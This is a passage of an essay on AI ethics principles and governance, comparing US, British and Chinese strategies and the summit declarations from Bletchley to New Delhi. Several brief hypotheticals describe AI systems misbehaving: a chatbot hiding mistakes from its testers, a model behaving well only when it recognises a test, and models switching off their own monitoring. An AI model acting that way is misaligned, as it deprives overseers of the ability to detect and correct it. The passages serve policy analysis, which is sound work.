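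"Meaningless" is too sweeping. An inspector could do little with "human values", but could check a hospital against UNESCO's rule on life-and-death decisions.

Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) accepts that high-level principles are a poor starting point for design rules, but argues that their main value is their influence on the culture of the people who build AI. An experiment in which people read a code once would not detect such a change. Hagendorff himself mentions that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military project, after its employees protested, though he thinks concern for the company's reputation may have contributed. But Seger's claim is hard to refute, because nobody has specified how much cultural change to expect or by when. A broad list's influence also depends on which principles readers notice, and the Asilomar list's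 supporters in California mostly overlooked technical alignment.

### Conflicts within a list

Most of these objections would apply to a list of any length. Jess Whittlestone and colleagues made the one that concerns bundling directly in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019). They argued that principles conflict in practice, that lists rarely explain how to handle the conflicts, and that researchers should concentrate on them. Jobin and colleagues found such conflicts in their sample. For example, developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while people may want their data left out.

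Oversight and privacy can conflict in the same way. Suppose a company's customer service program has learned to close difficult complaints without resolving them. Each case looks ordinary, and the pattern is visible only in a month of records. The company's list of principles includes both oversight and privacy, and its privacy officer properly deletes conversations after a week. The people responsible for oversight then have too little to examine. A more detailed clause might let only auditors keep anonymised records for 60 days. Without such a clause, the outcome depends on which department acts first.

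A list that covered only safety would have required the records without addressing customers' privacy. Its oversight clause would look stronger, but the company would still have to obey privacy law. Combining safety with other principles can therefore help a technical commitment if the drafters settle conflicts between them in advance. It does harm when they leave those conflicts to whoever applies the list, as the EU's expert group largely did despite its section on trade-offs.

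Later work has paid more attention to these practical questions. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of governance principles, draws on catalogues of responsible-AI practices and accountability metrics, and on the AI4People framework from which the EU group took "explicability". Metrics could give outsiders the test that most principles lack, provided somebody has the access and authority to apply them.

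### Joining the near-term and long-term camps

By 2019 people working on AI ethics had largely divided into two camps. One studied the harms of existing systems, such as bias and surveillance, and the other studied the risks of much more capable ones. In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that this division was a mistake because the concerns are connected. They said that research on making present systems robust and understandable may help with later ones, and that institutions founded now will shape how people govern later systems. If they are right, technical aims belong in a broad list, and its clauses on current harms could provide a basis for those on advanced AI.

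Carina Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, pointed out that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix together how capable the systems are and how distant, certain and extreme their effects are. The coin agent's fault was present, certain and harmless, but the same fault might be disastrous in a powerful system. Calling goal misalignment either near-term or long-term therefore leaves out part of the problem.

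Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way for the camps to cooperate without first settling their differences. They adapted Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. They argued that such an agreement is most suitable when policy is urgent and agreement on the underlying theory is a long way off. They acknowledged that a critic might deny the urgency, but that objection is harder to defend now that AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2021.

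Whether unresolved disagreement is productive depends largely on what people have left unresolved. A clause might require the operator of a hospital's drug-dosing system to be able to halt it within 60 seconds and to demonstrate this to an inspector every year. A patients' group might support the clause because dosing errors injure people, and a safety researcher because it sets a precedent for systems that could resist control. Neither has to accept the other's reason, and the inspector can check compliance by timing the shutdown, without having a view on AGI.

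The same two parties might instead agree only that the system "must remain under meaningful human control". The patients' group takes this to mean that a doctor will reconsider a dose on request, while the researcher takes it to mean that someone can switch the system off. If the hospital offers reviews but has no working switch, the patients' group would think the hospital has complied and the researcher would think it has not. The rule cannot be enforced until a court or regulator with the authority to choose a meaning does so.

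The EU group's passage on long-term concerns failed in this second way. The OECD's clause on overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems did better because it describes what people should be able to do, and governments could support it whether they had factory robots or advanced models in mind.

Stix and Maas warn that even a precise agreement can suddenly break down when new questions arise, and they regard it as a stopgap. The annual test would satisfy the patients' group as long as the system remained a simple program. If a later version could recognise the test and behave well during it, the researcher would want surprise tests and access to the model's internals. The patients' group might see no reason to spend the hospital's money on either. If the clause had a review date, they would at least have to reconsider the old test before it became meaningless.

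Stix and Maas also acknowledged that a "sloppily formulated" agreement could turn out worse. It may not reflect any convergence on particular policies, and may only add to the many principles that have little direct effect on policy. This description fits the clause on meaningful human control and many entries in the surveys.

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) looks for common ground in existing law on "negative" rights, which protect people from interference and include the rights to life and privacy. To show how widely published lists already support these rights, the paper cites Jobin and colleagues' counts of 60 documents for non-maleficence and 47 for privacy. This repeats the problem with wide categories, since a company that promised not to discriminate has not necessarily endorsed rules for advanced AI. The paper more convincingly criticises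 other work on AI and human rights for often omitting how protection could scale in the long term and how engineers could turn respect for rights into concrete technical solutions.

Human rights have an advantage over a new list of principles because courts define what they mean in practice. But courts mostly judge what people, companies and governments have already done, and they have no established way to examine, before anyone is harmed, what goals a model has learned. An alliance founded on human rights would therefore still need technical tests that existing case law does not supply.

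## 2016 to 2026: national strategies in the United States, Britain and China

Technical tests need money and specialist staff, which national governments can supply and most groups that publish AI principles cannot. Between 2016 and 2026 the United States, Britain and China all published broad principles for AI. They also created narrower documents or bodies: research plans in the US, a testing institute in Britain, and a risk framework from a standards committee in China. This allows a rough comparison between principle lists and the other places where a government can make technical commitments.

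### Value alignment in the US research plans

In October 2016, two months before IEEE's first draft, a White House council published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016). It sets priorities for federally funded research under seven strategies, which range from shared datasets to the supply of researchers. Strategy 4, on safety and security, has a paragraph on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The paragraph concerns systems that might one day rewrite much of their own software, and it calls for research on four topics:

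- self-monitoring architectures, which check that a system's behaviour stays consistent with its designers' original goals
- confinement strategies, which prevent a system's release while people are still evaluating it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users value or intend
- value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification"

The EU's expert group raised the same worry two years later in footnote 20, which it then deleted. The American paragraph was more useful to an engineer than the footnote, because it divided the problem into parts that somebody could work on. The last topic has a gap, however, because a framework that the system can't change might also be hard for people to change, and they would need to change it if the original values were wrong.

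The council also listed "goal misspecification" among the safety problems, meaning that the goals programmed into a system may differ from those the programmer intended. This is close to technical alignment, but it does not cover the coin agent, whose makers had a clear goal but whose training produced a different one.

The plan also uses "align" in the social sense in Strategy 3, which covers design that aligns with "ethical, legal, and societal goals". The two senses are easy to tell apart because each has its own chapter and research needs.

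On explainability, the council said researchers "must develop systems that are transparent" and able to explain their results to users. It acknowledged the difficulty, noting that techniques with built-in explanations, such as decision trees, were generally less accurate. It still added no qualifier like the OECD's later "where feasible and useful", and needed none because nobody had to comply with the plan. If nobody can yet achieve an aim, that is a reason to include it in a research plan, but in a list of principles it is a reason to soften the wording, as Yoshua Bengio suggested for "assured" in the Asilomar list.

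### Who asked for the research

Before the plan came out, the White House invited public comments on AI. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by MIRI, a non-profit institute that works on alignment, quotes from many of them. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on systems aligned with their users' values. Nick Bostrom, for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed four topics, including interruptibility (removing a system's incentive to resist human interference) and how to make algorithms "behave as intended when the feedback signal becomes sparse or disappears".

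Two years later the EU group's December draft used almost the same words in its condition about sparser feedback. The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, though the group may have taken it from the research literature rather than from the US government. Bostrom had presented the issue as an open problem, and the EU draft made it a requirement for existing products.

Other respondents were hostile or sceptical. The US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to a misunderstanding of the technology. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence. But it also called for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering, and wanted systems to follow values aligned with their users and society. The association could support much of the research without accepting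 Bostrom's reasons for it.

The White House took a similar position. In a companion report quoted by MIRI, officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified. It should address present risks to security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. Alignment was therefore a subject for research and had little influence on regulation.

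The value-alignment paragraph has no budget, agency or deadline of its own. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015, but that total covers the whole field.

### A reprint and a rewrite

The National Science and Technology Council (2019) updated the plan during Donald Trump's first term, keeping the title and repeating the value-alignment paragraph word for word. In a new passage on collaboration between people and AI, the Council added that designing "human-AI ethics and value alignment into systems remains an open research area".

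The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *RFI Response* (2022), a comment on the next revision, attributes that sentence to the 2016 plan, although it was added in 2019. The institute agreed with the sentence but wanted the government to specify whom systems should be aligned to, since a system that supports one person needs a different design from one that supports society as a whole. Asilomar principle 10 has the same gap. A research plan can leave it open more safely than a rule can, because researchers can study both designs while an inspector has to know which one to check for.

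The 2019 update also lists safety and security work that agencies had begun since 2016. The intelligence agencies' research arm had announced two programmes and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) one, all dealing with attacks on AI systems, such as corrupted training data. Other entries covered automated vehicles and military ethics, but none covered value alignment. Defence against attacks was probably easier to fund, because agencies with adversaries needed it and could measure it by counting how often a classifier mislabels altered images. The update kept the value-alignment paragraph after a change of president and party, but this is weak evidence that anyone acted on it.

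Under Joe Biden, the Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) removed the paragraph and its heading. The replacement text is more explicit about the danger, referring to "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" and to specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet numerical requirements without doing the task people wanted. But it omits the four research topics and concludes only that these risks "need additional research". The update lists metrics for "goal alignment" among open questions about security, and uses the phrase "values-aligned" in the chapter on ethics, where the values include equity, privacy and accountability.

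The meaning of interpretability changed in the same direction. The 2023 update uses the term to mean ensuring that users can understand a system's behaviour in context, which other documents call explainability. It treats this partly as a problem for research on communication.

These changes fit the dilution claim, since the 2023 update gives much more space to equity than earlier versions did. But the update also reorganised the whole safety chapter, and a paragraph about software that rewrites itself may have looked dated to people thinking about GPT-4. That would explain only part of the loss, because value learning was still a current topic.

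The update also improved on the earlier plans by reporting early research showing that a "human in the loop" is not always effective at catching errors, even though such a person can make a system seem more robust or fair. Few lists of principles include a warning like this, which applies directly to a clerk who approves every output without checking it.

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) lists five principles, including "Notice and Explanation" and "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback". These concern people affected by automated decisions, who might want a reason for a refusal or a human official to talk to. None of the five principles addresses the goals a system has learned.

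### Interpretability without the fairness agenda

The second Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* removed much of the social content and strengthened some of the technical content. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. Its item on "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" begins by stating that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood".

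This is interpretability in the engineers' sense, which the 2023 update had largely replaced. The item also names who must act. DARPA should lead a technology programme with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The next federal research plan should give the subject priority, and several agencies should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems. The item is better drafted, judged by the second of the four questions, than anything on alignment in the 2016 plan, but it still has no budget or date.

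The reason for the interpretability research in the Action Plan is military. Commanders will find it hard to use a model where lives are at stake if engineers can't predict what it will do. Interpretability therefore had military support that didn't depend on the fairness agenda, and perhaps never had. This counts against a strong version of the coalition claim, in which technical aims survive only when they are combined with popular social ones. A weaker version is harder to rule out, because nobody knows whether interpretability would have reached the Action Plan without a decade of broader documents that made officials familiar with it.

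The Action Plan's 103 recommendations also cover energy, exports, workers and free speech, so interpretability is still one item in a broad list, though the other items have changed. Some of them are also requirements about values. The plan recommends that federal agencies buy large language models only if the models are "objective" and show no ideological bias imposed from above, but it gives no test for this. It also recommends that CAISI evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". Here "alignment" means agreement with a party's political line, which differs from what either engineers or ethicists mean by the word.

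Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, saw bipartisan consensus behind many of the plan's provisions. It described the interpretability item, which accounts for three of the 103 recommendations, as being at the heart of the plan. ARI expected the rule on "objective" models to deepen partisan divisions, which suggests that the interpretability item was politically safer.

The Action Plan's military rationale may also narrow the research. Safety researchers use "AI control" for measures that keep a system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, such as having a trusted model check its work. The plan doesn't define the term, so an agency could spend the money on making a drone follow its operator's commands more reliably. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the system had learned to behave well only when observed. The item also doesn't help people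 find out why a program refused their claim for benefits.

### The American centre in 2026

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. It remained active at first, publishing evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. These publications are listed in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The audit found at least partial progress on most of the Action Plan's recommendations by late August 2026. It doesn't mention the DARPA-led interpretability programme or the new research plan. However, it couldn't verify the status of about a third of the recommendations, so agencies may have worked on both without publishing anything.

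The centre's position was already becoming less secure. In June a House committee had advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But a month later the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in office, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September 2026.

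By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders can therefore no longer check its findings. None of these changes required an amendment to the Action Plan.

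### Britain: from a sentence to an institute

Britain's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is mostly about growth, skills and investment, but in one sentence the government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". This wording treats misalignment as a separate risk from misuse or bias. The strategy gave the Office for AI the job of coordinating an assessment of long-term safety, but it didn't fund any alignment research.

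In March 2023 the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, with five principles for existing regulators to apply:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The British white paper's principles include neither alignment nor human oversight, although the principle on contestability gives people a way to challenge a harmful decision. Explainability is included with a qualifier, as "appropriate transparency and explainability". The omission of alignment is understandable because regulators were to apply the principles within their own fields. A medicines regulator can assess whether a diagnostic tool is safe for patients, but no British regulator was responsible for the goals of a general-purpose model. As in the US, the long-term concern appeared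 outside the principles, in this case where the white paper mentions existential risk from AGI as something that a central team might monitor.

Less than four weeks later the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. The taskforce focused increasingly on safety and became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute tests advanced models and does its own research. It depended on companies' cooperation for access to their models and had no legal power to stop a release, but it could hire specialists who understood the problem that the 2021 strategy had described in one sentence.

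In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and help with chemical or biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The risks they named all involve people misusing AI, so one might have expected research on misaligned systems to shrink.

In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with grants of up to £1 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and the AI developer Anthropic. By February 2026 further contributions, including some from OpenAI and Microsoft, had raised the fund to £27 million, and the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries. In 2024 a separate government research agency, the Advanced Research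 and Invention Agency, had started a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for the behaviour of AI systems.

Company donations create a conflict of interest because the institute also tests some donors' products. This affects a fund for basic research less than it would a testing team, since a better way to detect deception helps every laboratory. But the donors still have a reason to prefer research that makes their models easier to sell over research that would justify delaying them.

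### China: who controls what

Chinese documents have included control from the start. In June 2019 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight governance principles, including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and a principle usually translated as "secure and controllable". Under that principle, AI systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. Words such as "steadily" and "gradually" make the clause hard to break, because any improvement counts as compliance. The committee also called for continuing research into the risks of more advanced AI.

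The same committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) went further, stating that people should have the right to refuse an AI service and to withdraw from an interaction or stop a system at any time, and that AI should always remain under human control. An inspector could check whether a stop button exists and works. The norms don't address a system that might try to prevent someone from pressing it.

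"Controllable" has at least two meanings in Chinese policy. It can mean that people control a system, which is human oversight in the engineers' sense, or that the state controls how companies and citizens use the technology. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials have also used "secure and controllable" for equipment that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. The word for "secure", *anquan*, is also ambiguous because it covers both safety and security.

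Suppose a company runs a chatbot that never produces a forbidden political statement but has learned to hide its mistakes from the engineers who test it. The state controls the chatbot's use, but the engineers have only limited control over the system. A rival company's model reports its own errors and shuts down on command, but it runs on foreign servers that Chinese officials can't inspect, so the engineers control the system while the state doesn't control its use. Both companies could claim to comply with a clause that requires only "controllable" AI, and an official could reject either claim.

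The *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 covers both meanings. It was drafted by TC260, China's national standards committee on cybersecurity. It lists threats to political and social order alongside technical faults, including the difficulty of explaining the outputs of deep learning. It also warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. This warning is stronger than the passage the EU's experts had removed, yet it appears in a document that also deals with fake news and national sovereignty. Broad scope alone therefore doesn't lead drafters to leave such warnings out.

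Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control to the general principles and gave more attention to having humans make final decisions. On paper, the technical content became stronger with each Chinese document from 2019 to 2025.

TC260 also wrote detailed security requirements for generative AI services in 2024. A provider must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that it should refuse. The tests cover risks such as political content, discrimination and privacy violations. Neither version of the framework sets a comparable pass mark for stopping a system or detecting a hidden goal. One reason is political priority. Another is that judging whether an answer is forbidden is much easier than finding out what a model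 has learned to pursue. No other government had a pass mark for detecting hidden goals either.

China has no close equivalent to the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better ethical norms and stronger monitoring of AI risks, but leaves the methods to later rules.

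### Where technical content lasted

The American value-alignment paragraph lasted six and a half years, while footnote 20 of the EU draft lasted less than four months. But the American paragraph was easy to keep, because the 2019 update to the research plan reprinted most of the earlier text and nobody had to do anything differently as a result. Technical content can also last outside research plans. In China's broad lists of principles and risks, the clauses on control became more specific over six years.

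Spending is a better measure than survival, and by that measure Britain did the most of the three countries for alignment in particular, because researchers could apply to a named fund for a stated amount. The 2021 sentence contributed little to this. No funding followed it for two years, until ministers became worried about advanced models and created a body that could provide some.

A specialised institute doesn't guarantee continuity either. The British and American institutes began in the same month, and both governments removed "safety" from the names in 2025. Neither institute had a statute protecting its independence. Britain's alignment programme expanded after the renaming, while the American centre went through two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing. The two differed in budgets, leadership and ministers' support, all of which a later British government could also withdraw.

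## 2023 to 2026: summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi and after

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that recognised alignment as a problem. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same summit. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Over the four summits, the number of signatories tripled and the wording on alignment and control disappeared. A trade of technical content for support does not explain these changes well, because the most precise technical wording came from Seoul, after governments had already widened the agenda, and the United States and Britain both refused to sign the broad text in Paris.

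Seoul has two rows in the table because leaders and ministers signed different documents.

| Text | Signatories | Notable absences | Alignment or control | Oversight and explainability | Attached commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Russia | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "transparency and explainability"; "appropriate human oversight" | Support for a research network on frontier AI safety; further summits |
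| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India | None | None | Cooperation between AI safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight"; "misuse or misalignment" | "transparency, interpretability and explainability"; "meaningful human oversight" | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
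| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain | None | None, though AI should be "transparent" | A platform for public-interest AI; observatories on jobs and energy |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye | None | None | Voluntary charters, shared tools and training guides |

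These counts come from lists that governments published with the texts. Other counts are slightly higher, perhaps because some signatories joined late. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 for Paris, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 for New Delhi.

### Two lists in the Bletchley Declaration

Britain convened the first summit in order to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The term mainly meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the time. But *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with inclusive growth, human rights and the UN's development goals. It then lists issues governments need to address, including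 fairness, privacy, bias, explainability and human oversight. The signatories turn to frontier models only in the fourth paragraph, where they warn of misuse and problems of control.

The signatories mostly welcomed work that other bodies were already doing on fairness and privacy, which acknowledged the concern of a government that cared most about discrimination. Their own agenda focused on frontier AI, which Britain had called the meeting to discuss. They planned to build shared evidence about the risks and to develop policies in each country to deal with them.

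British ministers told the UK Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations before the summit. Some of those views were hostile. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and academics complained in an open letter, published days before the opening, that the summit neglected people AI was already harming. The letter probably came too late to change a text that 28 governments had to agree on, but the complaint was already familiar. The declaration also has a passage on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. As in issue linkage, this gave Kenya and Nigeria a reason to sign, although no government had to concede much.

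The phrase on alignment is closer to what engineers mean by the term than anything in the OECD or UNESCO texts. "Human intent" is narrower than the "human values" of the Asilomar list, and the same sentence lists intentional misuse as a separate risk. A chatbot that helps a fraudster as instructed is therefore a case of misuse, while the coin agent, which pursued a goal nobody had intended, is a problem of control. The EU later reused the phrase in its AI Act.

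However, the phrase describes a risk and doesn't commit anyone to reducing it. The closest thing to a duty comes three paragraphs later, where developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The signatories also encourage "context-appropriate" transparency about plans to prevent misuse and issues of control. These passages make developers responsible but give outsiders no way to tell whether a developer has done enough. Human oversight appears only in the list of general issues, after a paragraph on housing, employment and justice, which suggests that it refers more to people reviewing AI decisions than to people being able to shut a system down.

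China's signature is the best evidence that the broad text achieved something, since no other text in the series both mentions alignment and has the support of China and the United States. It is less clear that China signed because the text was broad. A Chinese government committee had declared in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control, so there was no obvious need to include fairness or development to get Chinese officials to accept a clause on control.

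The next day at Bletchley came close to providing the comparison needed to test the coalition claim. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies and agreed a narrower statement on working together to test models. The broad declaration had attracted 28 countries, including China, India and Brazil, none of which was among the ten countries that agreed the narrower text. But a host decides whom to invite to such a session, so the others may never have had the chance to refuse. The narrower text also concerned practical cooperation with companies, which is a bigger step than recognising a list of issues.

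### More topics and sharper wording in Seoul

Six months later the Seoul summit gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*, in the Maeil Business Newspaper, called the agreement on these two additions the summit's biggest achievement. If the dilution claim were right, the technical wording should have weakened.

The leaders' declaration, which the Australian government published in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), covers gender diversity, environmental sustainability and the digital divide, but mentions neither alignment nor human oversight. Its signatories were the same ten countries and the EU that had agreed the testing statement at Bletchley. The added subjects attracted no new governments at leader level, though this was again a meeting of a selected group.

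In a much more precise statement the following day, ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight by using deception, getting round safeguards, or copying itself without permission. They also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of advanced systems that act as agents.

The word "propensity" matters because a model may be able to escape control but have no tendency to do so. Suppose testers give two models 1,000 opportunities each to switch off their own monitoring. The first succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts but tries only when told to. The second succeeds in only 20 percent but tries 50 times without being told to, and so escapes monitoring about ten times. A test of ability alone would rank the first model as more dangerous. The ministers identified the right thing to measure, although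 propensity is harder to measure than ability because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

They also listed interpretability and explainability separately, which few broad documents do. Their wording on oversight is softer. Developers should implement safeguards "such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight", which makes oversight only an example, as in the similarly worded OECD clause 1.2(b), whose revised text ministers had adopted earlier the same month.

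The most demanding passage concerns thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify them, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This wording does not commit them to a result, but unlike the Asilomar and OECD clauses on control, the passage gives a named group of governments a task and a date.

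This statement also has whole chapters on innovation and inclusivity, which neither weakened its technical content nor brought in more countries. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time. China may have stayed out because of the sharper wording, but its absence could equally reflect the statement's emphasis on cooperation between safety institutes, a group dominated by American allies.

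### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

France and India hosted the third meeting, the AI Action Summit. Its statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, the future of work, sustainability and international cooperation. On safety, the signatories commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. The statement doesn't mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss, and it uses "align" only for governance efforts.

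The United States and Britain refused to sign, ThePrint reported. Vice President JD Vance gave the American explanation mainly in a speech at the summit, where he argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

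Vance wanted less regulation and Britain wanted governance spelled out more clearly, so no single amendment would obviously have satisfied both. Sebenius's warning that extra issues can destroy an agreement may apply to the American refusal, since the statement covers gender equality, sustainable development and market concentration, which the Trump administration did not want to endorse in an international text. If Britain's explanation is accurate, a statement can also lose a signatory because its content is thin, a possibility the coalition claim leaves out.

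That may not have been the whole explanation. A footnote in the draft limited the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so the summit format already excluded part of what Britain said it wanted. A year later Britain, like the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on global governance.

The Council of the EU circulated the draft of 7 February 2025 as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its paragraph on safety is identical to the final one, so negotiators did not remove a clause on control in the last three days, but they did change a sentence on governance. In the draft, the signatories had "worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance. In the final text, they only take note of discussions in other forums. *Statement on International Artificial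 Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, reports that a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups had spent seven months looking for points of consensus for such a map. Its two chairs issued their own statement about the work. The change shows that a large meeting could agree on little, even when the subject was a description of existing rules.

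Critics of the wider agenda thought governments had wasted a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about the risks of advanced systems. The United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, defended the wider agenda in a speech there. He said a few companies and countries held the power of AI while most developing nations were "left out in the cold", and warned of a world of "haves" and "have-nots".

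Guterres had a strong case for discussing access. Only a few countries have companies that build frontier models, so a summit about controlling those models leaves other countries little to do but endorse the result. But his argument supports adding clauses on development without requiring the removal of a clause on control. The ministers in Seoul had included both in a statement that Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia signed. The hosts of the Paris summit could have repeated that wording but chose other priorities.

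### New Delhi

India's summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts the earlier meetings' emphasis on frontier risks with India's focus on growth, social inclusion and sustainability.

*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has seven themes, including skills, science, energy and access to computing resources. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The passage closest to those subjects, "Secure and Trusted AI", calls for a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" and recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration. The signatories generally only "take note" even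 of the shared tools and guides that came out of the summit.

The Council of the EU's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft dated 10 February. It is almost the same as the text of 19 February, and the passage on security is identical. Any bargaining had finished by 10 February, so the two versions don't show whether anyone had asked for wording on human control.

The United States rejected the Paris text but accepted the New Delhi one. Both are very broad, so breadth can't explain the difference. The New Delhi text leaves out gender equality, market concentration and the UN's planned dialogue on AI governance, and it adds respect for national sovereignty and a preference for measures led by industry. China, Russia, Iran and Cuba could all sign it alongside the United States because it imposed no obligations on any of them.

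### Did the new signatories support technical work?

On paper, the wider agenda enlarged the coalition by at most 39 countries. Of the 87 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, 26 had been at Bletchley and New Zealand had joined them later. Another 21 are EU members that the EU had represented at Bletchley. The remaining 39 include Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Peru and Russia.

The declaration has no clause on alignment, control or oversight, so none of the 39 accepted one by signing. The coalition claim could still be right if some of them later joined technical work, and the international network of safety institutes is a good place to check for this. Governments agreed in Seoul to launch the network, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and its members develop methods for testing advanced models.

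*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, lists the network's ten members as of July 2026: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All ten had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so none of the countries that first signed in Paris or New Delhi had joined. Every member except Kenya belonged to the group that signed both the testing statement and the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Kenya offers some support for the coalition claim because it signed at Bletchley, where the text combined development with control, and then took on technical work. One case among so many signatories is weak evidence, but most of the newcomers lack the money and specialists to build an institute, and some had signed only five months earlier.

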